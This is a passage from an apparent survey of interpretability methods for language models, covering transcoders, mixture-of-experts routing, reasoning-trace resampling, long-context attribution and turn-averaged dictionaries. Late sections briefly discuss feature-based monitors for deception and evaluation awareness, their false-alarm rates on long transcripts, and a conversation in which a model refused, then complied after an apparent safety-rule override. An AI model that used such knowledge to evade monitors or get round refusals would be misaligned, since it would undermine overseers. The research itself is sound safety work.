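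Replacement errors are already large at 18 layers, where the full replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the selected prompts. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of replacement in image models with 12 layers. Averaged over layers, the CLTs explained between 85% and 95% of the variance, with the largest errors in the middle layers. Replacement preserved classification accuracy especially well when it covered only later layers, and when it covered all layers but only the class token, an extra position that gathers information about the whole image. Errors introduced in later layers have fewer layers in which to grow.

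The local replacement model exactly matches the original model on its own prompt, so its errors appear only when researchers change something. Ameisen and colleagues found that as these errors build up over the layers, the model's predictions of the direction of effects gradually become less accurate, while its predictions of their magnitude can be badly wrong. Larger dictionaries made the errors in magnitude worse. The researchers suspect this happens because the local model holds the rescaling of the residual stream fixed, while the original model adjusts it. Per-layer transcoders were more accurate than the CLT one layer after a change, but the errors of the largest ones then grew slightly faster.

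These results support claims about short stretches of a graph better than claims about long ones. The claim that one feature activates a second feature two layers later is fairly safe, but a claim about an effect 15 layers later needs to be tested separately on the original model.

### How deep the studied models are

Among the published CLTs for open models described here, the one for Qwen3-8B-Base covers the most layers, 36. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be deeper, but Anthropic's papers do not give its number of layers. The 62-layer version of Gemma 3 has no CLT. A feature that persists through 40 of its layers could take up 40 nodes in a per-layer graph, and one of the released four-layer crosscoders would merge at most four of them.

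### Cutting a graph down to a readable core

Most nodes in an attribution graph have little influence on the output, so researchers prune them. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence on the output, direct and indirect, and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of it. They then keep the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

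The pruning threshold is a matter of judgement. For the acronym prompt, the default graph has 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a graph with 137 nodes scores 0.83 and one with 27 nodes scores 0.58. Pruned nodes count as errors in these scores, and errors accumulate along a path, so pruning lowers the score more on long chains.

Researchers can prune the graph as they build it. They start from the output, find its most influential inputs, trace those back in turn, and stop at a chosen number of nodes. The amount of computation then depends on how many nodes they explore, not on how many paths are possible.

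Chatzoudis and colleagues pruned by layer instead. They recovered the original accuracy by keeping only the contributions of the four most important of 12 source layers to the final representation. Removing the most important layer caused a substantial drop. This shows which layers matter for accuracy but not what they compute.

A person simplified the Dallas diagram further than automatic pruning does, by deciding which features to group and which to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much influence such hand-made diagrams retain, because the diagrams often omit necessary but routine features, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem.

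## Do mixture-of-experts models need different methods?

Researchers designed transcoders for feed-forward blocks in which every token has access to the same neurons. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the router sends each token to only a few of a layer's experts, so the available neurons depend on the token.

The router has a learned vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each expert and scores the expert by its dot product with the layer's input $\mathbf{x}$. A softmax turns the scores into weights, the layer keeps the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts, and the output is the weighted sum of what those experts compute:

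$$s_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \mathbf{y} = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Some models rescale the routing weights of the chosen experts so that they add up to one, and some add a shared expert that processes every token.

Many leading open models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, including Kimi K2 and K3, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Trinity Large, from the US company Arcee, has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) lists Google's Gemini as an MoE model, but developers of closed models rarely publish how many experts their models use.

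### Why the router misleads attributions

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses the two with the highest router scores. If the scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, the first two experts get weights of 0.57 and 0.21. If a small change in an earlier layer raises the third score from 0.9 to 1.1, the third expert replaces the second, with a weight of 0.22. A gradient calculated at the original scores does not capture this switch, because the third expert's output was not part of the sum.

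Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much switching experts matters. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B on 158 multiple-choice questions. At one, two or three layers, they replaced an active expert with an inactive one and recorded the change in the gap between the correct answer's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. They compared these changes with predictions from gradients and second derivatives at five points between the original and the altered computation.

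On a subset of 24 questions, the average prediction error was 0.055 for Qwen and 0.12 for Gemma. When the researchers forced later layers to keep their original experts, the error fell by about 99% in both models. Using 20 points instead of five barely reduced the error. Gradients therefore describe an MoE model almost perfectly when its expert choices stay fixed, but those choices change in normal use.

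Xu and colleagues then built a better predictor of an intervention's effect. They record the outputs of the active experts and of some that narrowly missed selection, and use them to estimate the effect twice, once letting later layers switch experts and once not. Adding the difference between the two estimates to a gradient-based prediction reduced the error by 60% to 63% on Qwen and by 22% to 47% on Gemma. The new method also found 79% of the five most influential expert combinations on Qwen, compared with 63% for the five-point method. On Gemma, the share rose from 78% to 83%, a gain about as large as its standard error.

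The predictor currently takes more compute than running the altered model, so researchers are better off making the change and measuring the result. Turning off one dictionary feature usually disturbs a model less than replacing a whole expert. It may also cause fewer switches, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### What experts specialise in

Early studies disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects such as biology or mainly respond to particular tokens and syntax. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts do narrower jobs than either view suggests. For every expert in 14 layers of three open models, they found the 20 texts in which it wrote the largest vectors to the residual stream and had a language model describe its job from those texts. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another responds to the administrative geography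 of Iran. Given a description, a second model could usually tell texts that activated the expert from texts that activated others, with most F1 scores above 0.8.

Herbst and colleagues tested the labels further by writing new sentences from them. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should be active on "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to the target word in its layer. But the model they tested, OLMoE, uses only 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so this result shows little more than that the router chose the expert. It is still evidence for the labels, since the router would choose a random expert only one time in eight.

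Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached a different conclusion by studying the router's choices. A router score is easier to break down than an attention score because only one side of the dot product varies with the input. If an SAE rewrites $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of features with strengths $f_m$ and directions $\mathbf{d}_m$, then

$$s_i = \sum_m f_m(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_m) + \text{remaining terms}$$

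Each feature contributes separately to an expert's score, so there are no pairs of features to consider. Whether the router picks that expert still depends on the other experts' scores.

Lasy and colleagues studied the experts in one layer of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They grouped features by meaning into about 50 clusters and found the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. If each expert had a single subject, its 20 features would share one cluster. On average they fell into 11.3, compared with about 16.6 for features picked at random. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation. They suggest that an expert can handle several unrelated topics with little interference because those topics rarely occur together.

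They also combined the features into a written explanation of each expert and tested how well a language model could predict the router's choices from it. These explanations scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for explanations based on which tokens the expert receives, so much of the routing remains unexplained.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they describe experts differently. Herbst and colleagues look at the cases where an expert contributes most, while Lasy and colleagues include every token the router sends to it, even if it contributes little. The disagreement over single neurons has a similar source, since neurons look cleaner when researchers count only strong activations.

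An auditor who knew what each expert does would still not know where the model handles a given subject. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that matter most for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code in six open models. They ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and kept the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%.

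Of the neurons that made the list for only one domain, 66% to 83% were in experts where that domain was overrepresented. These experts made up 13% to 23% of all experts. The other neurons were scattered among the remaining experts. Deleting the "medical" experts to remove medical knowledge would therefore miss a sixth to a third of the neurons specific to medicine and damage other abilities that use the same experts.

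### Are experts easier to interpret than dense layers?

Herbst and colleagues compared neurons in MoE and dense models with sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a concept from only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model has a fairly clean detector for the concept. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming languages, single neurons in experts detected concepts better than single neurons in dense models. OLMoE beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts.

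The test favours MoE models in one respect. Herbst and colleagues trained and tested each expert's probe only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They also did not have enough memory to test the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3.

In his essay on neurons, Cammarata asked whether a typical neuron has one main job, and found dense and MoE models roughly similar in clarity. Herbst and colleagues asked whether a model has at least one good neuron for a given concept. A model with many more neurons can do better on that test even if its typical neuron is no clearer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) is more sceptical, citing evidence that the active units of MoE models remain polysemantic.

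Chaudhari and colleagues studied this question in toy networks, where they could count the features. Each network had to compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and recover them. One network was dense, and the others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension. As the number of experts grew, this ratio fell towards one, the point at which features no longer need to overlap. The dense network also reconstructed its input more accurately, although the gap narrowed with more experts, so the experts' features overlapped less partly because the experts represented fewer of them. In a language model, features from different experts can still overlap because all experts write to the same residual stream.

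Some researchers have designed MoE models to be interpretable from the start. MoE-X, from *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), uses wide experts whose neurons are mostly inactive and a router that favours sparse activity. Monet (2025) greatly increases the number of experts and builds ideas from dictionary learning into training. Developers would have to adopt these designs before training, so neither helps explain existing frontier models.

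### Dictionaries for models with experts

Goodfire trained two SAEs for DeepSeek R1 in 2025, the first public ones for a model of that size, and followed with one for Kimi K2 Thinking in 2026. According to Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, both R1 SAEs are attached at layer 37, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Because few outsiders can run R1, the company also released databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature.

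Steering R1 was harder than steering ordinary language models. *Paper of the Day*, a reader's summary of the work, reports that changing a feature from the first token of the answer failed, but worked after R1 had written its usual opening, "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". This difficulty probably has more to do with R1's training as a reasoning model than with its mixture-of-experts design.

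An SAE that reads a layer's whole activation vector receives the experts' outputs only after the model has added them together. The method therefore needs no changes for an MoE model, but it doesn't reveal which expert contributed what.

The alternative is to train a separate dictionary for each expert, but then each dictionary gets only a small part of the data. The table shows how many examples the average expert would receive from 16 billion tokens, the most that Lieberum and colleagues used for any SAE on Gemma 2. The DeepSeek figures come from *Assembly of Experts* (2025).

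| Model | Experts used per token | Share | Examples per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 1 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 500 million |
| Kimi K2 | 8 of 384 | 2.1% | 333 million |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | 1.8% | 286 million |

How much this matters for rare concepts depends on the router. In the earlier example, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appeared 40 times in the training data. If Kimi K2's router always sent it to the same eight experts, each of their dictionaries would train on all 40 examples. If the router spread the examples evenly across all the experts, each expert's dictionary would train on about one.

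Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, trained a separate dictionary of 512 features for each of the 128 experts at one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Each dictionary was used only when the router chose its expert. For comparison, they trained one dictionary for the router's first choice, another for its second choice, and so on, regardless of which expert held that rank. In another control, they shuffled the assignment of dictionaries to experts for every text. All versions could use up to 32 active features per token.

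| Dictionaries | Variance explained, SAE | Variance explained, transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| One per expert, 512 features each | 51.8% | 43.2% |
| One per rank, 8,192 features each | 48.1% | 34.7% |
| One per rank, 512 features each | 45.8% | 37.1% |
| One per expert, shuffled | 38.7% | 11.8% |

The expert dictionaries did better than the rank dictionaries, even though each saw only about 625,000 examples on average and each rank dictionary saw all ten million. At this scale, knowing which expert ran helped more than having 16 times as much data. Part of the advantage is built in, because each expert can write to at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions, and its dictionary doesn't have to represent the rest.

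Bistras and Johnson did not compare their method with a single dictionary for the layer's combined output, so the results don't show whether splitting by expert is better than ignoring the experts. They also did not check whether the features are interpretable or how the reconstruction affects the model's predictions. Training with their method took 10% to 16% more chip time than training the wide rank dictionaries.

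### Transcoders and graphs

Transcoders may have less to offer for MoE layers because these layers already have so many neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes transcoders trained on one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 131,584 neurons. A typical transcoder for a model of that size has 262,144 features, or about two per neuron. A perfect transcoder could therefore copy the neurons, using one feature for each neuron's positive activations and one for its negative activations, and there would be little point in training it. The trained transcoder had a close match for only 26% of the neurons, or 44% when training started from the neurons themselves. At Kimi K2's scale, a layer has up to about 800,000 neurons, so a transcoder would need well over 1.6 million features to be much larger than the layer it replaces.

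The same researchers built attribution graphs from neurons for 23 short prompts on Gemma 4 26B-A4B. In each layer, one or two of the experts the router chose carried most of the routed experts' influence, which would make the graphs easier to read. In most layers, however, the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts combined. The researchers could not tell whether routed experts matter less in those layers or the method underestimates them. The nodes are neurons, so the graphs can show which experts mattered for an answer but not why the router chose them.

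*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.68 between attention head activity and expert choice, and interprets it as attention guiding the router. The correlation doesn't establish this, because both could depend on the same features in the residual stream.

Nobody has published a full set of transcoders for a frontier-scale MoE model, or an attribution graph that explains the router's choices in one. Researchers can hold those choices fixed when they build a graph, as they do with attention patterns, but results from Xu and colleagues show that the graph's predictions can fail when an intervention makes later layers switch experts.

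Developers could also change the model to make routing easier to trace. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) proposes a separate state, used only for routing, to which layers write explicitly. Researchers could then see which layers influenced a choice of experts, but not necessarily what information those layers contributed, because the numbers in the state need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

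## Can the methods handle long contexts, long outputs and agents?

Most of the graphs and case studies described so far explain one output token after a prompt of a sentence or two. Frontier models also read whole code repositories, write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and act as agents that call tools and read the results.

### How the work grows with length

A dictionary with 300 active features per token (the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235) would produce 30,000 nodes on a 100-token prompt and 300 million on a million-token input. A feature can influence features at its own position and at every later one, so the number of possible connections grows with the square of the length, from about 450 million for the short prompt to 45 quadrillion for the long one. Most of them carry almost no influence, but a method still has to find the ones that do.

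Attention has the same problem even without a dictionary, because each head has a weight for every pair of positions. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) calculates that one head's pattern for 100,000 tokens takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The paper counts 34 layers with 8 heads each in Gemma 3 4B, so storing all of the model's patterns would take about 5.4 terabytes. (The paper gives 3.84 terabytes, which doesn't match its own inputs.) A million tokens would take 100 times as much. Software that runs models avoids storing full patterns by computing them in blocks and discarding each block, but researchers need to keep some of the patterns to study them.

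Many recent studies leave inputs of more than 100 tokens to future work, according to Rosser and colleagues. Long outputs add to the difficulty. An attribution graph traces influence back from one output token, so explaining a reply of 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 graphs, each covering a slightly longer input than the last. Graphs with fixed attention patterns also leave out how the model finds the relevant passage, which is a large part of answering a question about a long contract.

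### Why one forward pass is the wrong unit

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. The model samples each token from the probabilities that one forward pass computes, and every later pass takes that token as input. Suppose the model gives "So" a probability of 70% and "Wait" 30%. An attribution graph could explain those probabilities, but not why this run continued with "Wait", because that was chance, even though everything the model wrote afterwards depends on it.

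An attribution graph of the last forward pass may explain little about how the model reached its answer. The model has often already written the answer a sentence earlier, so the graph would correctly show that it copied the number. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that a single forward pass is too fine-grained a unit for models that read their own output. They analyse sentences instead, which are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps of reasoning.

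### Finding the sentences that change the answer

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. They chose ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time and collected one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A language model sorted the sentences into types, such as making a plan, recalling a fact, calculating, or expressing uncertainty.

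They first tried an existing method, which interrupts the model after each sentence, makes it answer immediately, and repeats this 100 times to see how the answers shift. Sentences containing calculations shifted the answers most. But an early sentence can commit the model to a calculation that it carries out much later, and the immediate answers don't reflect that influence.

Their own method lets the model finish. For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations from the point just before it and 100 from the point just after it. Let $T_i$ be the sentence that the model wrote in place of $S_i$, $A'$ the final answer in those runs, and $A$ the final answer in runs that keep $S_i$. The importance of the sentence is

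$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only the runs in which the new sentence means something different, since a paraphrase of $S_i$ reveals little about what happens without it. If, for example, the model reaches the right answer in 40% of the runs without a sentence and 90% of the runs with it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the importance is about 0.75. A sentence that leaves the answers unchanged scores zero. The condition has a price: if the model writes much the same sentence in 95 of 100 runs, only five are left for estimating its effect.

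Measured this way, plans and expressions of uncertainty (including decisions to go back and try again) mattered more than calculations and recalled facts, although calculations made up a third of all sentences. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. The share of runs that ended correctly fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. That led it to the right answer, which is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal the importance of sentence 13 at all.

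Resampling one average solution takes about 30 million generated tokens, because each of its 144 sentences gets 100 continuations that cover, on average, half the text. The true number is somewhat lower because the researchers ignored sentences after the model had settled on an answer. The number of tokens grows with the square of the solution's length, so the same analysis of a million-token run would take about 1.7 trillion.

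### From the text to the activations

The resampling results show, at the level of the text, that the model's answers depend on sentence 13. They don't show which features or heads made the model write that sentence, or how later forward passes used it. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not match its internal reasoning, so a sentence could change the answer for reasons other than the ones written in it.

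They therefore also averaged each attention head's weights over pairs of sentences and found "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. Heads that did this on one half of the problems tended to do it on the other half (correlation 0.67). Plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks received most of this attention. Switching off receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen heads.

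In a third test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. This measures a direct effect inside the model, although blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

The three methods agree only weakly. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads had a rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. The blocking test and resampling had a correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these last two correlations substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Still, researchers using different methods would often pick out different links between sentences. A sentence's position in the text also confounds the receiver-head results.

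### Tracing attention through long texts

Most attention connections in a long text can probably be ignored. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) reports that the last token of a 4,000-token input placed 75% of its attention on a small number of tokens, especially in deeper layers. Only a few heads seem to retrieve information from the text. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, switching off a small set of heads in Qwen3-8B lowered its score from 0.55 to 0.08 on one question-answering benchmark and from 0.62 to 0.20 on another. Switching off random heads changed the scores by at most 0.05.

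The Stream algorithm uses this concentration to avoid computing full attention patterns. It groups tokens into blocks of, for example, 32 and searches for the $k$ earlier blocks that matter most to each block. To do this, it divides the earlier text into $k$ stretches, cuts each in half, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring halves, and repeats the halving and selection until the stretches are one block long. Memory use then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The algorithm scores each half using only one of its blocks, so it can discard a half that contains an important block it didn't score.

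The researchers look for the smallest $k$ at which the model still produces the same first two output tokens. On reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this removed 97% to 99% of the attention links. They also tested Gemma 3 1B on finding a planted sentence in texts of up to 20,000 tokens. They could remove 90% to 96% of the links there, and the remaining ones still showed the connection to the planted sentence.

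For a text of 1,000 tokens, Rosser and colleagues compared the links at $k = 6$, where the model found the needle, with those at $k = 3$, where it failed. The comparison showed two routes by which information seemed to travel from the needle to the output. They make no causal claims, since the method ignores feed-forward blocks and two matching tokens are a weak test of whether the computation is intact. Many links also remain. At 10,000 tokens a head has about 50 million pairs of positions, and 1% of that is 500,000.

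The algorithm also picked out different receiver heads at different text lengths. With stronger pruning, the model failed to find needles near the end of texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, because late positions have more earlier blocks to choose from but the same $k$.

Draye and colleagues trained OLMo-7B to use fewer attention links, which avoids having to prune the model afterwards. They also fine-tuned dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B with a context window of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version used about 0.4% of its attention links and did as well as the dense one on needle-in-a-haystack tests (91.9% against 91.8%).

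### Averaging over a turn

Sparse tracing shortens the list of attention links, but the number of active features still grows with every token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, change the unit that the dictionary describes. The work came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They average the residual stream over all tokens $t$ in a turn $T$, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

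$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\mathbf{x}_t$$

A turn then has at most about 128 active features, whether it is ten tokens long or ten thousand. Averaging also removes much of what changes from token to token, such as grammar and the choice of the next word, and keeps what lasts, such as topic and tone.

SAEs with 32,768 features were trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a million public chatbot conversations. In one test conversation, the assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The most relevant features of the turn-averaged SAE were about wrong answers to number puzzles. An ordinary SAE had features for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake.

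A language model then judged how well each SAE's feature descriptions characterised 2,000 turns. In pairwise comparisons, it rated the turn-averaged descriptions more complete than those of the other versions 88% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the descriptions alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with the ordinary SAE's strongest features. Averaging loses details that distinguish one text from another. The preference for turn-averaged features also depends on the judge's setup. It fell to 49% when the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's reply, a common way to control the format.

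The reconstruction errors show the trade-off too. Here an error of 1 is what an SAE would get by always predicting zero.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested version trains half of its features to reconstruct the average and all of them to reconstruct single tokens. It nearly matches the specialised SAEs on both tasks, but its descriptions did worse than those of the turn-averaged SAE in every test.

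For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, averaging over each turn reduces the number of candidate nodes in a four-layer graph from 128,000 to about 5,000. Der and colleagues built one for a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a request, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. The graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, and pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. From these they selected a chain by hand. It starts with features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns, passes through a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and ends at a feature for repetitive text. With an ordinary SAE, the chain led back to features for chemical names and a data format.

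They tested the method more systematically on 300 conversations of two, four and six turns, by changing a feature throughout a turn and measuring the effect on a later feature. The effect was almost always in the predicted direction. The correlation between predicted and actual effect sizes was lower for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones, and it fell as conversations got longer. Completeness and replacement scores rose with length, so longer conversations look better explained by those scores even though their individual edges are less accurate. The researchers leave open why the scores rose. The 14-turn example is more than twice as long as any conversation tested.

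Another experiment used a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with its own instruction, and asked eight questions that each called for one of the instructions. The relevant paragraph's share of the influence was always higher than with a neutral request, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points with turn averages. For the maths question it rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, still below an equal share among the 12 paragraphs (8.3%). Someone without the neutral request for comparison would not have identified the paragraph.

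Turn averages work especially poorly for long outputs. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens in one turn and the command that matters is 20 tokens long, the command makes up 1% of the average. The graph also treats the whole transcript as given, including the tokens the model sampled, so it cannot show that the conversation might easily have gone differently.

### Dictionaries with a sense of time

An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately and applies its sparsity penalty to each one. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that features on different tokens are independent, and that the number of features a token needs stays the same throughout a text. Neither assumption held in the two models measured. The activations of the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation, and the estimated number of independent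 quantities in the activations rose steadily with position. A fixed number of active features may therefore describe the later parts of a text less well than the beginning.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation in two:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{x}_{p,t} + \mathbf{x}_{n,t}$$

The predictable part $\mathbf{x}_{p,t}$ comes from an attention step over earlier tokens, and the novel part $\mathbf{x}_{n,t}$ is a sparse sum of features that represents what the context did not supply. After training on a billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as the best ordinary SAE.

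The two parts captured different things. The researchers separated slow changes in the activations from fast ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow changes, while ordinary SAEs reached at most 0.37. In 50 artificial stories with clear scene changes, the predictable part was similar for tokens in the same scene and different across scenes. It also reflected the correct reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, while ordinary SAEs grouped the words according to the misleading first reading.

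These tests used stories and single sentences, so the benefit for very long texts is still a guess. The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel part, so the predictable part has no short list of features that a person could read. The novel part has a fixed number of active features per token, so its list still grows with the length of the text.

Researchers also disagree about how a lasting concept appears in the activations. Temporal SAEs, an earlier design by Bhalla and colleagues, are trained to favour features with similar strengths on neighbouring tokens. Der and colleagues object that concept features often activate at scattered positions, and give this as their reason for averaging over the whole span.

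### Detectors on long text

A detector that works well on short messages can become useless on long ones because it has more chances to give a false alarm. Suppose a feature used to detect deception gives a false alarm once in 100,000 tokens. It will wrongly flag about 1% of 1,000-token chats, but over a million-token run it will give ten false alarms on average, so nearly every harmless run gets flagged. To wrongly flag only 1% of these runs, an auditor would have to raise the threshold until false alarms occur once in 100 million tokens, and would then miss many weaker signals. Averaging the scores over the run avoids this, but it dilutes a brief signal, as turn averages do.

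Long transcripts also contain kinds of text that the detector's training data may lack. An agent's transcript, for example, is full of file listings, error messages and web pages that look like neither side of a chat. Der and colleagues trained SAEs only on the assistant's turns and tested them on the user's. At the latest layer they tested, the reconstruction error was 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns, and training on both removed most of the difference. These results don't show whether detection would also get worse, because they measure only reconstruction.

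### What researchers can do with an agent's transcript

Anthropic's interpretability team described its usual procedure in June 2026. The team finds transcripts in which a model behaved in a worrying way, looks for important features that were active in them, and then uses those features to monitor other transcripts or to build attribution graphs. Typical examples are features for distress and for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The team reports that even a short transcript can have thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or other things irrelevant to safety.

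The Claude Opus 4.6 system card reports using contrastive prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, but still calls studying transcripts with SAE features unwieldy. This kind of search can show that a feature was active when the model misbehaved, but testing whether the feature caused the behaviour requires changing it and running the model again.

Rerunning an agent from a given step is harder than regenerating the solution to a maths problem. Each continuation needs the files, web pages and other programs to be in the state they were in at that step, and some actions, such as sending an email, have effects outside the test. A researcher could replay recorded tool results, but only until the model makes a call that the original run didn't contain.

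None of the methods for long inputs described in this section was tested on an agent with tools. The longest input in these studies was a 30,023-token research paper on computer graphics, which Der and colleagues treated as a single turn. Kimi K3's context window is about 33 times as long. The average over the paper activated features for graphics, programming and academic writing, although the paper was about 150 times as long as a typical training example. The researchers selected it and one other document from a pool of about 50. The result shows that the dictionary's features can identify the topic of such a text, but it doesn't explain anything the model wrote in response. Draye and colleagues consider interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

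## Can explanations of single prompts be combined into an account of the whole model?

A method that traced every step of an agent's run would still explain only that run. An attribution graph is a local circuit, valid for one prompt. A global circuit describes connections that hold across inputs, so it would also apply to prompts nobody has tried. The Dallas graph shows that "Texas" features promoted "say Austin" features on one prompt. A global account would describe what the "Texas" features do on any prompt, and everything that can activate them.

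### Why local graphs do not add up

An account of the whole model built by merging thousands of single-prompt graphs would cover common behaviour but miss most of the rare behaviour that auditors look for. Each graph contains only the features that were active on its prompt and the connections they used there. If a connection matters on one prompt in a million, a sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one that uses it.

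Features also change role with context. Anthropic's interpretability team compared two features that both respond to the word "green". On the question "What is the color of grass?", both were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Inhibiting the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second changed nothing. Someone who studied only that prompt would dismiss the second feature. But when the team asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

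Merging graphs also requires a rule for handling differences between them. Part of one feature's influence on another runs through attention, whose pattern changes with every prompt, so the same two features can have a strong edge in one graph and none in another. A global account has to specify when each case applies, and averaging the edges loses that information.

### Reading the connections from the weights

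Researchers could skip the prompts altogether. If feature $i$ writes along the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a later feature $j$ reads along $\mathbf{e}_j$, the direct connection between them through the residual stream is

$$V_{ji} = \mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$$

This number is the same on every prompt. Researchers call it a virtual weight because it is computed from other weights and not stored in the model.

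Superposition makes it difficult to combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model, because it gives a feature nonzero virtual weights to many unrelated features. These connections, called interference weights, exist only because features overlap.

In an invented example, the residual stream has two numbers. A later feature for French word endings reads along (1, 0) and activates when its input exceeds 0.7. Three earlier features write to the stream.

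| Earlier feature | Direction | Virtual weight to "French ending" |
|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 1 |
| HTML code | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Mention of Belgium | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.28 |

The HTML connection serves no purpose. At strength 1 it contributes 0.6, which is below the threshold, so it does no harm and training doesn't remove it. The Belgium connection is useful because, when a short text activates "French text" at only 0.5, a mention of Belgium raises the total to 0.78 and switches the later feature on. A researcher who kept only the large virtual weights would discard the Belgium connection and keep the HTML one.

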